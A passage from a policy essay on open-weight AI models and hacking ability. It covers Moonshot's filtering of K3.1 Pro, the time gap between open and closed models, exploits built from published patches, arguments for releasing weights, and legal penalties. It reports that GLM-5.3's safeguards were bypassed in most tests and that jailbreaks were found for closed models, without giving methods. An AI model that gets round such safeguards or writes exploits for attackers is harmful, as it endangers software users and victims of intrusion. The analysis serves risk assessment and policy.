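Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points on its predecessor. The cuts took back 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. The failure rate did double, from 9.5% to 19%, but persistence can make up for much of that. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt independent, a 19% failure rate over three attempts would mean failing 57% of single attempts, and a fourth attempt would lift the score to

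1 − 0.57⁴ ≈ 89%

Some tasks will stay out of reach however often the model tries, so the real gain from a fourth attempt is probably smaller.

Moonshot's cuts probably achieved so little because they left in programming, the main skill needed to attack software. Moonshot couldn't remove it from a model it sells to programmers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents, and attacking software takes some facts of that kind, but mostly programming. K3.1 Pro also started from the same base as K3, so it kept whatever the base had learned about security, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training. And the test gives the model the source code and a hint, much like the questions that came with the paper's summary.

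Moonshot argues that an open model shouldn't push the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro doesn't, because it trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. That comparison leaves out the closed models' safeguards. When someone asks Fable 5.2 to write an exploit, the request goes to a weaker model, but anyone who has downloaded K3.1 Pro can use its full ability.

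AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two models on three new simulated company networks. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, though neither got through the hardest network. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations in June, but by November anyone could download a comparable model.

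### How long the gap lasts

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from about two to seven months, depending on the ability and the method. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had a given score on a general index and the day the weights of an open model with an equal score became public. AISI and Epoch AI make similar comparisons, and Barry reports Epoch AI's results for computer security in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

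| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when released |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 175 days when released |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer security | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Computer security | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

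The gap also grows by a day for each day without a new open release. K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind on 4 November to 93 on 3 December. AISI thinks the gap in computer security has stayed about the same since July, after narrowing from between 6 and 10 months in 2025. AISI's December result is consistent with that, since K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5.

The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed companies also have models they haven't released. But an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for his target, and open models improve even if the gap stays the same. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average. Kimi K3, a month later, got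 to step 17 and finished the whole attack once in ten tries, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The network had no active defenders, so a well-guarded company would be harder to attack.

The delay gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have equally good tools. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

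A repair protects people only once they have installed it, though, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 of computing each time. A dentist who hasn't updated his software for a year gains nothing from a five-month delay. The problem is worse in biology, because nobody can send the public an update against a new virus, and a vaccine can easily take longer to develop than the gap lasts.

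Developers of open models can add some delay themselves. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards and gave chosen security partners early access, as described in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough time to patch a few urgent flaws, but not thousands.

Z.ai had also added classifiers, monitoring and refusal training. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has accused it of copying Anthropic's models, so these results deserve some caution. But the British and American government testers had similarly found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

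### Why release the weights at all

Open models can cost much less to use than closed ones. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long hacking run would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers also benefit from the lower prices. A business can also run an open model on its own computers, so no provider sees its data. This would suit the banks and law firms that objected to Anthropic storing data for 30 days.

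Some safety research requires a model's weights, because researchers can't study its internal signals or retrain it without them. Karne's study of overlapping safeguards used an open model from Google, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own model's weights so that others could study the effect of the text missing from the training data.

Having their own copy of a model protects users from losing access because of a provider's or government's decision. When the government order took Fable 5 offline for 19 days, a company with a downloaded model could have carried on working. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, an advocate of open software, describes needs that commercial providers have little reason to serve, such as those of a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model small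 enough to run on a phone without a signal.

Those examples are a good argument for open models in general, but a weak one for publishing a model that can break into company networks, because a cassava model doesn't need that ability. The argument for publishing the most capable models has to rest on defence. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's view that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain free software should have advanced tools too, instead of a few firms controlling them. The hospital in Oslo that couldn't get Mythos 5.1 would benefit from such access. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI.

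SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this argument is overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Safeguards on closed models also fail. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 in tests, according to The Next Web, but Google and xAI can fix a flaw for every user at once.

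The case for release is stronger in computer security than in biology. A model that finds software flaws helps the software's owner as much as it helps an attacker, provided the owner fixes them. Very few people have a legitimate need for a model's help in making a virus more dangerous, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a developer can remove much of the relevant knowledge without damaging the model's other abilities. A developer that publishes weights without at least trying this has little excuse, although nobody has yet shown that it works as well in a model the size of Kimi.

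### Penalties without a provider

The law against extortion applies whichever model the man uses. But he no longer risks a ban, and the police can't get his conversations from the provider. In the earlier example, a $100,000 penalty had an expected cost of $1,000. With an open model, the chance of detection may actually rise from 0.5 to 1, because the dentist will certainly notice that his records are locked. Suppose that without an account to trace, the chance of identifying the man falls from 0.2 to 0.05, while the chance of punishment stays at 0.1. The expected penalty is then

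1 × 0.05 × 0.1 × $100,000 = $500

These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented, but they show that losing the provider weakens punishment least for crimes that victims report. A spy who secretly copies a mailbox may never be noticed, and a provider's review of its logs was one of the few ways to catch him. The police also usually learn of a crime only after the harm, whereas a provider can close an account while the user is still planning it.

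Developers can also try to control misuse through licence terms, by publishing weights on condition that users don't do certain things and suing those who break the condition. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Licence restrictions can work against an identifiable business with money to lose, but they add almost nothing against an extortionist who already risks prison.

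Lawmakers could also place duties on the sites that distribute models. The Take It Down Act makes websites remove intimate images on request, but this duty doesn't cover models that can produce such images. The EU's AI Act goes further. Its exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't extend to banned practices, so publishing a nudification model for free doesn't avoid the ban. If the main sites removed such models, people acting on impulse would have more trouble finding them, though determined users would trade copies elsewhere.

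The United States has so far done little about general-purpose open models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed models and reportedly leave out open ones, so the models with the most safeguards get the most scrutiny. A government can also forbid its agencies and contractors to use a particular model. This may protect official data and lose the developer some customers, but it has no effect on criminals who have their own copies of the model.

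If the police identify the man, they may find his conversations on his own computer, much as police in Ohio found the AI tools on Strahler's phone. If he has deleted them, no company has another copy.
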